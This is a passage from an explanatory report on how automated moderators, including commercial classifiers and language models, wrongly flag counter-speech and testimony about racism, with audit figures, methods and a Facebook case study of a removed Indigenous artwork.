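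However, the way they found the posts probably made the task easier than it would be on a real site. For acts, they searched Reddit for phrases like "black people" and "black guy". For recalls, they searched for "As a black woman", "I'm a black man" and "Microaggressions", and added accounts from a Tumblr site that collects them. A model could do well just by learning those phrases. Many of the acts also came from forums like r/darkjokes and r/unpopularopinion, while many of the recalls came from forums like r/Blackladies and r/interracialdating. Only four forums were searched for both, so a model could also do well by telling jokes from personal stories, without learning to tell racism from testimony.

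The model could also only label a post as an act or a recall, because it was trained on nothing else. Most posts on a neighbourhood site are about unrelated things, such as lost cats or parking, and the model would have to give each of them one of those two labels. A site could avoid this by first using another program to pick out the posts about racism. Chiril and colleagues arranged their two models for sexism this way.

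#### Which words mattered

To find out what the model relied on, Gunturi and colleagues used a method called integrated gradients. It starts from a blank input, moves towards the real post in small steps, and adds up how strongly each word affects the model's score along the way. The model represents each word as a list of numbers. If $x_i$ is one of those numbers, $x'_i$ is its value in the blank input and $F$ is the model's score, the contribution of $x_i$ is

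$$(x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \theta(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\,d\theta$$

As $\theta$ goes from 0 to 1, the input changes from blank to the full post. A word's contribution is the sum of all the numbers for that word.

Some of the contextual words that mattered associate Black people with objects tied to negative stereotypes. The researchers took the 40 words most indicative of each class and read every post that contained at least one of them. These posts included 490 acts and 626 recalls, or about a quarter of all acts and half of all recalls. So about three-quarters of the racist posts contained none of the words most typical of racist posts. A moderator couldn't replace the model with a list of words, and it would be hard to write rules telling users which words to avoid.

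Acts and recalls also had a lot in common. Both discussed appearance, criminality, ability, personality and sexual stereotypes, and both used first-person pronouns and language about an out-group. The statements "I'm just being honest about them" and "I heard what they called me" share several of these features. Some of the overlap arises because people respond to testimony with more racism. Gunturi and colleagues found that a large share of the acts in their data were comments reacting to recalls on the forum r/BlackPeopleTwitter. If a program removes the testimony but leaves the subtle insults below it, it moderates only the person who was insulted offline and then again online.

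#### Whose labels count as correct

The labels came partly from workshops with six Black and nine non-Black participants, most of them students. When participants disagreed, Gunturi and colleagues treated the Black participants' answers as correct. One disagreement concerned a post whose writer wondered why Black people all do so well in sports and guessed that they were "naturally athletic". All the Black participants called it a microaggression, because it credits achievement to inborn physical ability and ignores differences between people. Two of the non-Black participants didn't, because the sentiment seemed positive.

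These two people made the same mistake that a classifier would make if it judged hatefulness by emotional polarity. A classifier trained on their labels would learn not to flag compliments that rest on racial stereotypes. This example covers only one post and two people, but Gunturi and colleagues report more generally that non-Black participants missed microaggressions in seemingly innocent questions and statistical claims.

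There was less of this expert labelling than the description suggests. The paper reports at least three labels for each of the 3,264 posts, which would take nearly 9,800 labels. Fifteen people labelling about 300 posts each would have produced only about 4,500. The researchers also annotated posts and may have supplied the rest. Six Black participants could have covered at most about 1,800 posts, or 55% of the collection. The remaining posts had no label from a Black participant that could settle a disagreement.

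## Commercial moderation services and language models used as moderators

In 2024, five commercial moderation services wrongly flagged between 1% and 77% of harmless posts, depending on the service and the dataset. *Lost in Moderation*, the audit that produced these figures, gives good evidence that the names of some groups raise a post's score, and weaker evidence that cheerful words lower it. Counter-speech made up only 6% to 9% of the wrongly flagged posts that the auditors read, but this doesn't show how often the services flagged counter-speech. Some sites are now replacing such services with language models that follow written instructions. The newer models do much better on short test sentences, but there is little evidence about how they handle real counter-speech and almost none about how they handle testimony.

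### Five services and four datasets

The auditors tested Amazon Comprehend, Google's Natural Language API, Microsoft's Azure Content Moderator, OpenAI's moderation endpoint and Perspective. A website sends one of these services a text and gets back scores for categories such as insult, threat or hate. The auditors couldn't look inside the programs, so they sent about five million queries between March and August 2024 and studied the scores.

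The texts came from four datasets. ToxiGen consists largely of machine-written sentences, and its hateful ones tend to insult a group without slurs. SBIC also concentrates on stereotypes and implied insults, but people wrote its posts. Civil Comments has longer comments, averaging 48 words, and HateXplain has short posts, many of them crude. Each cell below gives the percentage of harmless texts that the service wrongly flagged, followed by the percentage of hateful texts that it missed.

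| Service | ToxiGen | SBIC | Civil Comments | HateXplain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 7.2 / 51.9 | 12.9 / 25.1 | 7.5 / 8.1 | 44.2 / 20.0 |
| Google | 39.1 / 35.5 | 50.3 / 22.4 | 58.4 / 1.8 | 76.8 / 4.0 |
| Microsoft | 16.4 / 63.9 | 32.0 / 42.0 | 20.4 / 28.1 | 61.2 / 10.3 |
| OpenAI | 5.6 / 33.2 | 9.0 / 53.4 | 17.1 / 25.6 | 41.1 / 8.9 |
| Perspective | 1.2 / 75.4 | 21.8 / 55.0 | 3.3 / 20.9 | 42.3 / 20.6 |

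(OpenAI's 33.2% for missed hate on ToxiGen is probably a misprint, because its published accuracy of 70.3% implies about 54%.)

Perspective wrongly flagged 1.2% of the harmless texts in ToxiGen and 42.3% of those in HateXplain. It also missed three-quarters of the hate in ToxiGen, where hateful sentences can be calm, such as one claiming that the amount of melanin in someone's skin determines their worth. A program that reacted mainly to harsh wording would produce this pattern, because it would miss calm hate and flag crude but harmless posts.

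A service's false positive rate on one dataset poorly predicts its rate on a particular site. Perspective did well on Civil Comments, but Jigsaw, which built Perspective, also published that dataset. Google's service flagged at least half of the harmless posts in three of the four datasets. It flagged 385 of 400 ToxiGen sentences about Jewish people, although half of the 400 were harmless. A site that deleted everything the service flagged would lose nearly all harmless discussion of Jewish people that resembled those sentences.

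Some of the errors may arise because the services and the datasets define hate speech differently. The auditors chose the service categories that best matched each dataset's labels and used the highest score among them. If a service gave a rude post a high score for "insult" and the dataset labelled the post as not hateful, the audit could count a reasonable score as a false positive.

### Swapping group names

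In the second experiment, the auditors swapped the names of marginalised groups for those of dominant ones, such as "gay" for "straight" or "Muslim" for "Christian". They used 34 such word pairs in 25,738 pairs of template sentences and 9,190 pairs based on HateXplain posts.

In their simplest examples, "Being Muslim is fun" scored an average of 0.42 across the five services, "Being Christian is fun" 0.36 and "Being Asian is fun" 0.21. Negative emotion can't explain these differences, since none of the sentences expresses any. But all three averages are below 0.5, so a group's name in a friendly sentence is usually not enough for a flag. Like Jin and colleagues' templates, the pairs compare protected groups only with each other (Christians and white people are protected too), so they can't reveal an effect that all the names share.

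Scores depended on the word used for a group as well as on the group itself. "Gay" raised scores by an average of 0.24 compared with its counterpart, while "LGBTQ+" raised them by only 0.05. The auditors suspect that "gay" appears in training data mostly in posts labelled as hate speech. Words for Latino and Asian people often lowered scores. OpenAI's service showed the least bias.

Group names don't explain every service's errors. Google's service often misjudged posts about Muslims, yet it didn't react strongly to the word "Muslim", as the auditors had expected it to. They suggest that related words such as "Islam" might be responsible. The results from real posts are also less reliable than those from templates. About 97% of the HateXplain posts used for Muslims were hateful, leaving only about 120 harmless ones. Swapping a name can also change what a post means. For example, changing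 "Christians run the government" to "Jews run the government" turns it into an old conspiracy theory.

### How much each word moves the score

The third experiment used Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a result among the players who produced it. Here the players are the words in a post and the result is its score. The method hides some of the words behind a placeholder, reveals one more and records how much the score changes. A word's Shapley value is the average change over all the orders in which one could reveal the words:

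$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[f(S\cup\{i\})-f(S)\bigr]$$

$N$ is the set of all $n$ words in the post, and $f(S)$ is the score when only the words in $S$ are visible. A post of 20 words has about a million possible sets $S$, so software has to estimate the values. Even with estimation, the auditors had to send requests to Perspective and Microsoft continuously for two weeks.

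Shapley values don't show whether a classifier reacts to words separately or in combination, which matters for counter-speech. Suppose a classifier gives a blank post a score of 0.1, "Muslims" alone 0.2, "vile" alone 0.2 and the two together 0.8. Revealing "Muslims" first adds 0.1 and revealing it second adds 0.6, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.35. The value of "vile" is the same. A second classifier that scores a blank post 0.1, each word alone 0.45 and the two together 0.8 would also produce values of 0.35, although it adds two separate effects and the first classifier reacts mostly to the combination. Perspective's results on HateCheck suggested that combinations were the main problem, and Shapley values alone can't confirm or refute that.

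The auditors calculated values only for posts that a service had misjudged, then averaged them over similar words. These were the five highest-ranked words for each service on ToxiGen:

| Service | Raised the scores of harmless posts | Lowered the scores of hateful posts |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | dumb, asshole, homosexuality, caucasian, rites | steel, waiting, brave, play, psychology |
| Google | weapon, mormon, drunk, hindu, bullying | lucky, chapter, playing, character, a word fragment |
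| Microsoft | dumb, crap, child, breast, holy | health, episode, three word fragments |
| OpenAI | gay, kill, chinese, muslim, christians | lucky, between, send, health, natural |
| Perspective | terrorist, a racial slur, queer, black, are | lucky, define, protect, greatest, a word fragment |

Many of the words that raised scores name groups, including 26 of the first 50 on Google's list, and others are insults. None names an emotion such as anger or grief. This is weak evidence against the idea that the writer's emotion causes wrong flags, because people can express anger without naming it. Some of the words name harm, such as "kill" and "bullying". On HateXplain, Google's list also included "raped" and Microsoft's included "violence". People may need these words to report what someone did to them.

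Among the words that lowered scores, "lucky", "brave" and "health" helped hateful posts to pass, much as a cheerful emoji helped hate get past GPT-3.5. This is the reverse of the problem with angry counter-speech. It fits the emotion explanation better than anything in the other column, because the services seem to treat a positive word as evidence against hate even when the post is hateful. But "steel" and "chapter" rank just as high, probably because they happened to appear in a few posts. The auditors also read 1,086 hateful posts that the services had missed, and attributed 4% to 9% of each service's misses to positive terms and 19% to 28% to implicit hate.

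### Reading the wrong flags

Two of the auditors also sorted 928 wrong flags from ToxiGen and HateXplain by type. The table shows the main types as a percentage of each service's wrong flags.

| Type of post | Amazon | Google | Microsoft | OpenAI | Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counter-speech | 9 | 9 | 7 | 6 | 9 |
| Neutral mention of a group | 20 | 18 | 27 | 15 | 6 |
| Description of a hateful topic or event | 16 | 35 | 9 | 12 | 16 |
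| Slur used without hate | 16 | 5 | 16 | 13 | 23 |
| Reclaimed slur | 6 | 0 | 4 | 10 | 0 |
| Hateful after all | 3 | 3 | 2 | 10 | 13 |
| Unsure | 10 | 17 | 9 | 13 | 11 |

The counter-speech row gives the share of wrong flags that were on counter-speech. It isn't a false positive rate, which would give the share of counter-speech that a service flagged. Suppose a service makes 220 wrong flags on a dataset, 20 of them on counter-speech. The row would show 9% whether the dataset contained 20 pieces of counter-speech, all of them flagged, or 2,000, of which the service flagged 1%. The auditors didn't count the counter-speech in ToxiGen and HateXplain, so their figures are compatible with either case.

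Differences between the services are also hard to interpret. Based on the error rates, Perspective wrongly flagged about 50 posts on ToxiGen and well over 2,000 on HateXplain, so its column almost entirely reflects HateXplain. Roughly a quarter of Google's wrong flags came from ToxiGen. A service can therefore have a high share of one type because it made more mistakes on the dataset where that type is common. With fewer than 200 posts per service on average, a gap between 6% and 9% could easily be due to chance.

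The posts were difficult to judge. Cohen's kappa was 0.61 on the posts that both auditors coded independently, excluding those that either had marked "unsure". The auditors could see the Shapley values while coding. If only a group's name stood out in those values and the sentence was otherwise neutral, they coded the post as a neutral mention, so the large share of neutral mentions isn't fully independent evidence that names cause the errors. For OpenAI and Perspective, nearly a quarter of the supposedly wrongly flagged posts were in fact hateful or unclear.

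There was no code for testimony, so a post about being bullied for being gay would presumably have been coded as a description of hateful events, along with news reports and even conspiracy theories. There was also no code for angry or sad posts, so the reading can't show what share of the errors involved emotion.

### What a threshold can mend

A threshold can't change the order of the scores, so its usefulness depends on how well a service ranks posts. A common measure of this is the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen hateful post scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. It is 50% for random scores and 100% for a perfect ranking.

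On ToxiGen, Perspective's AUC was 82.9%, but it classified only 61.6% of the sentences correctly. It ranked most of them sensibly but flagged far too few, so a lower threshold would have caught more hate with a modest increase in wrong flags. On HateXplain, its AUC was only 70.2%, so a threshold high enough to spare most of the harmless posts would have missed much of the hate. Google's AUC on HateXplain was 52.2%, so its scores hardly distinguished hate from harmless posts at any threshold.

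A low overall false positive rate or a good AUC can hide serious mistakes on counter-speech when a dataset contains little of it. Choosing a threshold that protects counter-speech requires comparing the scores of counter-speech directly with those of hateful posts.

Operators get little help choosing a threshold. Amazon and Microsoft gave no guidance, according to the auditors, and Google warned customers that they "should not depend on the scores for reliability or accuracy". Perspective's documentation was better. It explained, for example, that a comment with a score of 0.9 isn't necessarily more toxic than one with 0.7, because the score measures how likely a comment is to be toxic, not how severe it is.

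A threshold can also stop working when the provider retrains the classifier. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reports that when researchers rescored a well-known set of text prompts with a later version of Perspective, about 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 changed the other way. Jigsaw had retrained the model without letting users keep the old version. A site that had chosen a threshold to spare counter-speech would have had to retest it after each change, and might not have known that the model had changed.

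Hate is also much rarer on real sites than in the audit's datasets. Tonneau and colleagues found that about half of the hateful tweets in their sample of a full day on Twitter were among the 3.2% with the highest scores. Since 0.29% of tweets were hateful, a threshold at that point would flag 3,200 of every 100,000 tweets. About 145 of those would be hateful, and about 145 other hateful tweets would be missed. Perspective still ranked hate better than any other conventional classifier they tried in each of the eight languages. In English, the other classifiers included the final one that Vidgen and colleagues had trained on texts written to fool it. That classifier had scored 95% on HateCheck, so a large gain on test sentences doesn't guarantee a good ranking of ordinary tweets.

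Tonneau and colleagues recommend using the scores to decide which posts people should review. Human reviewers can recognise a quotation that a classifier missed, but they may be less helpful with testimony, since users of the neighbourhood platform also flagged accounts of racism disproportionately often.

### Language models as moderators

A language model can read instructions, so a site can explain its own rules instead of accepting a company's categories. Without instructions, different models apply quite different standards. In *Model-Dependent Moderation*, Fasching and Lelkes (2025) compared seven systems on more than 1.3 million artificial sentences. Most were hostile sentences that began "All [group] are [insult]" or "Some [group] are [insult]" and nearly always went on to urge hostility, exclusion or harm. The researchers repeated these for 125 groups and deliberately gave the language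 models no definition of hate speech. The table shows the average score for the same hostile sentences about two of the groups.

| System | "Woke people" | Christians |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral's moderation endpoint | .94 | .97 |
| DeepSeek V3 | .65 | .71 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | .54 | .64 |
| Perspective | .51 | .59 |
| GPT-4o | .46 | .59 |
| OpenAI's moderation endpoint | .42 | .81 |

The scores aren't on a common scale, so 0.5 from one system and 0.7 from another needn't lead to different decisions. The difference between the columns is more informative. Christians are a protected group and "woke people" are not, so only the sentences about Christians are hate speech under the HateCheck definition. OpenAI's endpoint separates the two groups clearly, but Mistral's hardly does, which suggests that it reacts to hostile phrases whoever the target is. A site that used Mistral's endpoint might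 well flag furious posts about racists, although the phrases in the experiment are harsher than most counter-speech.

Some of the harmless sentences in Fasching and Lelkes's experiment praise a group but call it by a slur, as in "All [slur] are great people." According to the Annenberg School for Communication, where both researchers work, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Mistral's endpoint treated the slur as harmful anyway, while the other systems seemed to judge by overall sentiment. Judging by sentiment would help people who reclaim a slur cheerfully, but it could lead a system to flag people who quote the same slur in anger. The experiment can't test this because all its harmless sentences are neutral or positive.

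More recent models still disagree with people about ordinary comments. Yue and Vance adjusted several models to flag 7.5% of comments from news sites, the same share that human raters had called toxic. Claude Haiku flagged 37% of the toxic comments and Claude Sonnet 38%. Because both Claude models flagged as many comments as the raters did, more than 60% of their flags were on comments the raters hadn't called toxic. Each flagged about 5% of the non-toxic comments, as did three open-weight models. Toxicity is partly a matter of opinion, so some of these disagreements are probably not errors. Yue and Vance don't give separate rates for comments that object to hate.

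#### Giving the model a policy

Tonneau and colleagues gave GPT-5.1 a written definition of hate speech and told it not to flag posts that were merely offensive or political, but its precision on real tweets was still very low. Their prompt didn't mention quoted hate, counter-speech or testimony, which might partly explain the result. It also asked for a 1 or a 0 instead of a score, so an operator who wanted fewer wrong flags would have had to rewrite the prompt.

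Better instructions can help a great deal, as the experiment on teaching GPT-4 about use and mention showed, but they can also have unintended effects. Wang and Song repeated part of their HateCheck experiment after adding HateCheck's own definition of hate speech to the prompt. They hoped this would stop some models from overlooking hate against women, since the definition lists sex as a protected characteristic, but it made no significant difference. Hy4 Preview missed 13 hateful sentences about immigrants that it had caught without the definition, because the definition lists national origin but doesn't name immigrants. DeepSeek Flash cited the definition in deciding that a threat to murder "that woman" was not hate speech, although it called the same threat hate speech for all six other groups.

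So a model can follow a policy literally where the policy has a gap, yet interpret a clear rule in its own way. This adds to the risk that a rule exempting only condemnation will not protect people who give testimony. Wang and Song measured how the definition changed how much hate against each group was missed, but they report no figures for its effect on sentences that quote hate.

Asking a model how sure it is helps identify wrong answers only with some models. In Wang and Song's experiment, a correct answer from GLM-5.3-Flash had higher confidence than a wrong one about 93% of the time, so a site could send the model's less confident answers to a person. For MiniMax M3.1 Flash, the figure was only 78%.

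### What replaces Perspective

Perspective is still running in early December 2026 but will shut down at the end of the month. Jigsaw says it is closing the service because AI has advanced and demand for a separate tool has fallen. It stopped accepting new requests for access after February and does not directly help users move to another service.

Hartmann, who also led the 2025 audit, and his colleagues looked at the main alternatives to Perspective. Detoxify is free and anyone can run it, but its developers trained it on data released by Jigsaw, so it inherits much of Perspective's definition of toxicity. Its developers warn in the documentation that it scores profanity as toxic "regardless of the tone or the intent of the author", so it is likely to flag a reply that swears at a racist. OpenAI's moderation endpoint is also free, but its 13 categories are fixed, and OpenAI can change the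 model behind it at any time. Llama Guard and ShieldGemma, Google's downloadable equivalent, take a policy as part of the prompt. Hartmann and colleagues point out that this leaves the definition of hate speech to whoever writes the prompt.

They also report that Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of a text, a limit that its published documentation didn't mention and that a replacement could easily avoid. If someone quoted a long hateful post and then answered it, Perspective could have scored only the quotation.

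Some of Perspective's mistakes may persist in language models after the service is gone. Companies have used it to remove "toxic" text from language models' training data, and researchers have used it to evaluate the models. If the filtering removed a lot of counter-speech, later models had fewer examples of people quoting hate to reject it. Hartmann and colleagues make this argument about text by Black and LGBT writers, and it seems plausible for counter-speech too, but nobody appears to have measured the effect.

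Forums that used Perspective are already switching to language models. On the support site of Discourse, which makes forum software, people who asked what to do after Perspective's shutdown were advised to combine a language model with automatic rules. Discourse's customers use a feature called "Triage by Persona", which each forum can adapt to its own community. For example, a support group for victims of racism could instruct the model not to flag members' stories for containing slurs, which it could not do with Perspective.

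### How much of the error remains

Automated moderators now wrongly flag far fewer short English sentences that quote hate to condemn it. Perspective flagged 84% of them in 2020, while MiniMax, the weakest of Wang and Song's four models, flagged 16% in September 2026. There seem to be no comparable figures for the leading American models of late 2026.

Progress elsewhere is smaller or unknown. A 2026 study found that counter-speech was still among the hardest categories for strong models in several Southeast Asian languages. The latest error rates on real replies written by experts are for GPT-4. The main test on accounts of racism dates from 2024, and nobody appears to have repeated it with newer models. No commercial service or language model now in use seems to have a published error rate for harmless posts that express anger or sadness about hate.

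A site leaving Perspective could fill part of this gap for itself. Until December 31, it can collect counter-speech and testimony from its own archive, run the posts through both Perspective and the replacement, and have people who write such posts check the flags. It should also include some real hate to check that the replacement catches it.

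## An Indigenous artwork removed from Facebook as hate speech

In August 2021, Facebook removed a post in which an Indigenous artist mourned children who had died at Canadian residential schools. The title of the artwork quoted a hateful slogan. One classifier flagged the post as possible hate speech with low confidence, and another predicted that it would reach a large audience. The system then sent the post to a human moderator, who removed it, and a second moderator rejected the artist's appeal. The slogan probably triggered the flag, but Meta, which owns Facebook, didn't disclose which words the classifier had flagged. The classifier played a fairly small part in the removal, since both moderators judged the post to be hate speech even though it plainly stated its purpose.

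### The post and its removal

The post showed a wampum belt, a North American Indigenous art form in which woven shells record stories and agreements. The artist had titled it "Kill the Indian/ Save the Man", a slogan from Richard Henry Pratt, the army officer who founded the first US federal boarding school for Native American children. At least 150,000 Indigenous children went through similar schools in Canada, and at least 4,100 died, according to the Oversight Board's *Wampum belt* decision. Meta created the Board to review its moderation, and the Board's rulings on individual posts bind the company.

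The artist made the belt in response to the news in May 2021 of unmarked graves at a former school in Kamloops, British Columbia, where the authorities had confirmed 200 probable burial sites. The artist listed phrases that went with the images, such as "Theft of the Innocent" and "Evil Posing as Saviours", and apologised for any pain the work might cause survivors. The artist also wrote that the post's "sole purpose is to bring awareness to this horrific story".

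| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Early August 2021 | The artist publishes the post. |
| The next day | Classifiers pick out the post and a moderator removes it. |
| Later in August | The artist appeals, and a second moderator confirms the removal. |
| 27 August | Meta restores the post because the Board has selected the case. |
| 28 September | The Board asks Meta what it told the artist. |
| 30 September | Meta tells the artist that the post is back. |
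| December 2021 | The Board overturns the original removal. |
| 7 January 2022 | Meta answers the Board's recommendations. |

Before Meta removed the post, people had viewed it more than 4,000 times and shared it more than 50 times, and nobody had reported it. Meta took almost five weeks to tell the artist that it had restored the post, and blamed the delay on human error.

### The classifiers and the moderators

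The second classifier based its prediction on contextual signals. Sending a doubtful post to a moderator because many people may see it is a reasonable policy. If a post has a 20% chance of being hate speech and an expected audience of 10,000, leaving it up would expose an average of 2,000 people to hate speech. Leaving up a post with a 90% chance and an expected audience of 100 would expose an average of 90. But the policy also sends popular art about atrocities to moderators more often, as the Oversight Board pointed out, so it works only if moderators can recognise counter-speech.

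An appeal should catch many mistakes if the second moderator judges independently. If moderators wrongly removed one in ten posts of this kind and their mistakes were unrelated, only one post in a hundred would fail both reviews. In practice, their mistakes are probably related. Both moderators in this case worked in the Asia-Pacific region, may have known little about residential schools, and followed the same internal guidance. Under that guidance, moderators had to remove content that included hate speech when the writer's intent was unclear, and even a clear statement of intent was not always enough to keep a post up.

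Meta couldn't explain why the error happened twice, because its moderators don't record reasons for their decisions. It told the Board that the moderators didn't need to know the history, since the artist had stated the purpose of the post. That seems right, so ignorance of Canadian history is at best a partial excuse.

#### What triggered the flag

Meta told the Board that "Kill the Indian" counts as violent speech about people of a particular race or ethnicity, which falls in the most serious category of Meta's hate speech rules. That explains which rule the slogan appears to break, but not how the classifier produced its score.

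The quoted wording is still the most likely trigger. It puts a violent verb next to a group's name, a combination that Perspective nearly always flagged in HateCheck. The name alone is a less likely cause, since Facebook users routinely write "Indian" to refer to Indigenous people or people from India. Tone is harder to rule out because, although the artist isn't angry at the reader, "evil", "theft" and "concentration camp" are strongly negative words that could also have affected a classifier's decision.

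Meta could have tested this by rescoring the post without its title, and then with the title but without the other negative phrases. When the Board asked about the classifier's performance and thresholds, Meta replied that it didn't have enough time to prepare the information. Meta keeps its classifiers' predictions for at least 90 days. That period had passed by December, so the original score may no longer have existed.

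### What the exception requires

In 2021, Facebook's rules allowed people to share someone else's hate speech "to condemn it or raise awareness", but required them to "clearly indicate their intent", which the artist had done. The Board also found that the post would have been acceptable without an explicit statement of intent, because the story, the quotation marks around the title and the readers' comments made its purpose clear.

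The current wording, in Meta's *Hateful conduct* policy, covers people who repeat a slur or quote another person "in order to condemn the speech or report on it". It no longer requires people to indicate their intent, only that the intent be clear. Moderators may still remove a post if they find the intent unclear.

The words "report on it" are useful for testimony. They should protect the bus passenger's post even though she condemns nobody, as long as the moderator sees that she is reporting an insult to herself. If someone posts the same insult and adds "I'm only repeating what I hear", their intention is less clear, and Meta could remove the post.

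Another exception applies to Meta's ban on calling people "monsters" because of their race or religion. Writers can use the word to describe a group that carried out violent or sexual crimes. If a group of white men beat her son, a mother can call them monsters.

Meta (2022) explained that it removes implicit hate speech only when it can reasonably understand the context and the user's intent, especially if the post might be condemning hate. For explicit hate speech, the guidance in the artist's case had been to remove the post when the user's intent was unclear. Someone who quotes a slogan in full to expose it may therefore be more likely to have their post removed than someone who hints at the same idea and means it.

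### How Meta answered the recommendations

The Board recommended that Meta tell users when a restoration results from the Board's work, and Meta did so. The other two recommendations were about finding out why moderators make such mistakes.

One recommendation was to test whether moderators decide more accurately when they know they are reviewing an appeal, ideally with some context from the user. Meta replied in *Oversight Board Selects Case Regarding a Post Depicting Indigenous Artwork* that it already did such research. In 2018 it had given people a text box for their appeals and told moderators that someone had already reviewed the post. Only 2% of what people wrote supported overturning the decision. Many people just expressed frustration or disagreed with the rules. A 2020 experiment with a menu of reasons and a text box was more promising, though Meta gave no figures for it.

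In its remaining recommendation, the most important for counter-speech, the Board asked Meta to measure how accurately it applies the exceptions for condemnation and awareness raising, and whether a moderator's location affects that accuracy. Meta had no sample to test, because moderators marked posts as allowed without recording why. Its automated systems didn't identify posts covered by an exception either.

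Meta ended up testing only whether moderators' accuracy varied by location. It gave 20 samples of hate speech content from one large market to moderators at five sites and collected 3,000 responses. Accuracy differed by no more than about five percentage points between sites, and the differences weren't statistically significant. An average of 150 responses per sample is plenty, but 20 samples are very few. Meta didn't report how many of them, if any, were counter-speech, and it acknowledged that it hadn't tested the exceptions. It also said its overall precision on hate speech was "consistently very high", but it shared the figures only with the Board, and there could still be many mistakes on counter-speech.

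In a later review of Meta's responses, the Oversight Board nevertheless rated this recommendation as implemented. Meta's *Oversight Board recommendations*, a status table updated in June 2026, lists it as complete, but only "in part". The research on appeals is still in progress.

#### Asking people why they posted

An earlier case led to a more practical improvement. The Board had asked Meta to let people say in an appeal that their post falls under an exception, and by February 2023 Meta was testing a menu of six reasons (Meta, 2023). The artist could have chosen either "I'm defending myself" or "It's to raise awareness, educate or protest". Meta kept the options broad because many people don't know the exact exceptions. The June 2026 table lists this work as complete, but Meta was still assessing whether to prioritize such appeals for human review, five years after it first responded to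 that idea.

The menu could also help Meta build the sample it lacked. Experts could review a few thousand appeals from people who said they were raising awareness, and keep the posts that were counter-speech. The sample would leave out posts by people who never appeal, so Meta couldn't use it to estimate how often it removes counter-speech. It would be good enough to test whether a new classifier or new guidance repeats the known mistakes.

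### Fewer removals since January 2025

In January 2025, Meta relaxed its hate speech rules, dropping bans on calling gay people mentally ill and on calling women "household objects or property", according to BusinessWorld's *Meta’s oversight board rebukes company over policy overhaul*. It also cut back its automated enforcement, saying it would stop scanning for less severe violations and rely more on users to report them.

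Meta also deleted "I hate", "I can't stand", "vile" and "disgusting" from its examples of what people may not say about a protected group. The policy's introduction still bans expressions of disgust, so it is unclear whether "Muslims are disgusting and I'm sick of them" breaks the rules. If Meta retrained its classifiers on the new rules, they might flag fewer rebukes that contain these words, but they would then miss more of the insults that people are rebuking.

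Meta removed or otherwise acted on 3.4 million pieces of hateful content on Facebook in the first quarter of 2025, its lowest figure since 2018, according to Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes*. EMARKETER's *Meta’s content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals* gives a figure of 7.4 million for a year earlier, which makes the drop 54%, but it attributes both numbers to Facebook and Instagram combined.

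Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) says that enforcement mistakes in the United States also fell by half, and Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) gives a drop of more than 75%. But Social Media Today observed that a company that removes far less content will naturally make fewer mistakes. If a tenth of hate speech removals were wrong in both years, a 54% fall in removals would also cut the wrong ones by 54%, without any improvement in judgement. The comparison is rough, because Meta's figures for mistakes cover all its policies in one country. The larger drop of more than 75% may reflect some real improvement.

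Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) adds that Meta wrongly removed less than 0.1% of the hundreds of billions of pieces of content produced in a quarter. Even for 100 billion pieces, 0.1% would be 100 million mistakes. The total also includes holiday photos and birthday wishes that no classifier would flag, so the percentage is a poor measure of how often counter-speech is wrongly removed. The report says the error rate was otherwise steady in late 2025, but the number of false positives more than doubled.

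Meta's enforcement reports also count restored posts, but those counts can't replace an error rate because they leave out wrongly removed posts whose writers didn't pursue an appeal or whose appeals moderators wrongly rejected. Until the Board stepped in, the removal of the wampum belt post would have looked like a correct decision that a second review had upheld.

It is unclear whether the post would stay up today. Nobody reported it, so a system that relied only on reports would not have removed it. But Meta now handles calls for violence under a separate policy, and it still scans for severe violations, which might include the words "Kill the Indian". According to Meta, the violence policy makes an exception for people who condemn violent threats or raise awareness of them. Relying on reports could also make things worse for some writers, given how often neighbours flagged descriptions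 of racism.

The digital rights group EFF condemned the overhaul for allowing more anti-LGBTQ+ speech, but thought that less automatic flagging and more staff for appeals could in theory reduce censorship. People who benefit from fewer wrongful flags often also have to read the additional abuse. The Oversight Board asked Meta to examine how the changes might harm LGBTQ+ people and to report every six months. A year later, Meta still listed that request as "assessing feasibility".

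### Rights after a removal in the European Union

The EU's Digital Services Act gives users some rights that the artist lacked. A platform that removes a post or makes it less visible must tell the writer which rule it applied, why it thinks the post breaks that rule, and whether software detected the post or made the decision. The writer then has at least six months to complain free of charge, and the platform may not let software alone decide the complaint. If the complaint fails, the writer can take the dispute to a certified outside body, whose decision isn't binding, or go to court.

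The law covers users in the EU, so it presumably would not have applied to the artist. It might have helped in a similar European case, mainly because a moderator who has to explain why an artwork about dead children attacks Indigenous people may notice the mistake. Sending a standard message that the post contains hate speech would help much less. The right to human review would have added little, since two people had already reviewed the post. The outside body would be more useful because its staff don't work under the platform's guidance.

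Restoring a post later doesn't make up for the weeks it was missing, or help people who saw it disappear and felt less welcome. It also depends on the writer complaining. The Oversight Board warned that people may censor themselves when a platform labels such a post hate speech and upholds that decision on appeal.

### When counter-speech is itself abusive

The artist's post is easy to judge because it insults nobody. But some angry counter-speech is abusive, and a site may have good reason to remove it. So a classifier that flags many replies to hate isn't always making many mistakes.

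For *A Fine-Grained Taxonomy of Replies to Hate Speech*, Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2023) collected 3,654 short replies to hateful comments from 35 Reddit forums with a reputation for hate. Of the 1,505 replies that opposed the comment, about two-thirds addressed what it said, and the other 503 addressed its author. Of those 503, 252 were insults such as "you are just trash", which is about one in six of all opposing replies. Only 66 opposing replies (4%) expressed sympathy or sorrow for the people under attack.

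Albanyan and Blanco found that 38% of Twitter replies that opposed a hateful tweet attacked its author. Their definition of an attack is broader and includes making fun of someone or questioning their beliefs. Only 21% of the opposing replies gave a reason for disagreeing. Replies that didn't oppose the tweet were much more common, and 22% of them added more hate.

Yu and colleagues also found that replies aimed at the author contained more negative words and more words of disgust than replies aimed at the content. A classifier that reacts to such words will therefore tend to flag the more abusive part of counter-speech. This gives the objection some force, but an insult to a person who posts hate is usually not hate speech. Here are four invented replies to someone who has written that Muslims are disgusting:

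| Reply | Target | Hate speech under the HateCheck definition? |
|---|---|---|
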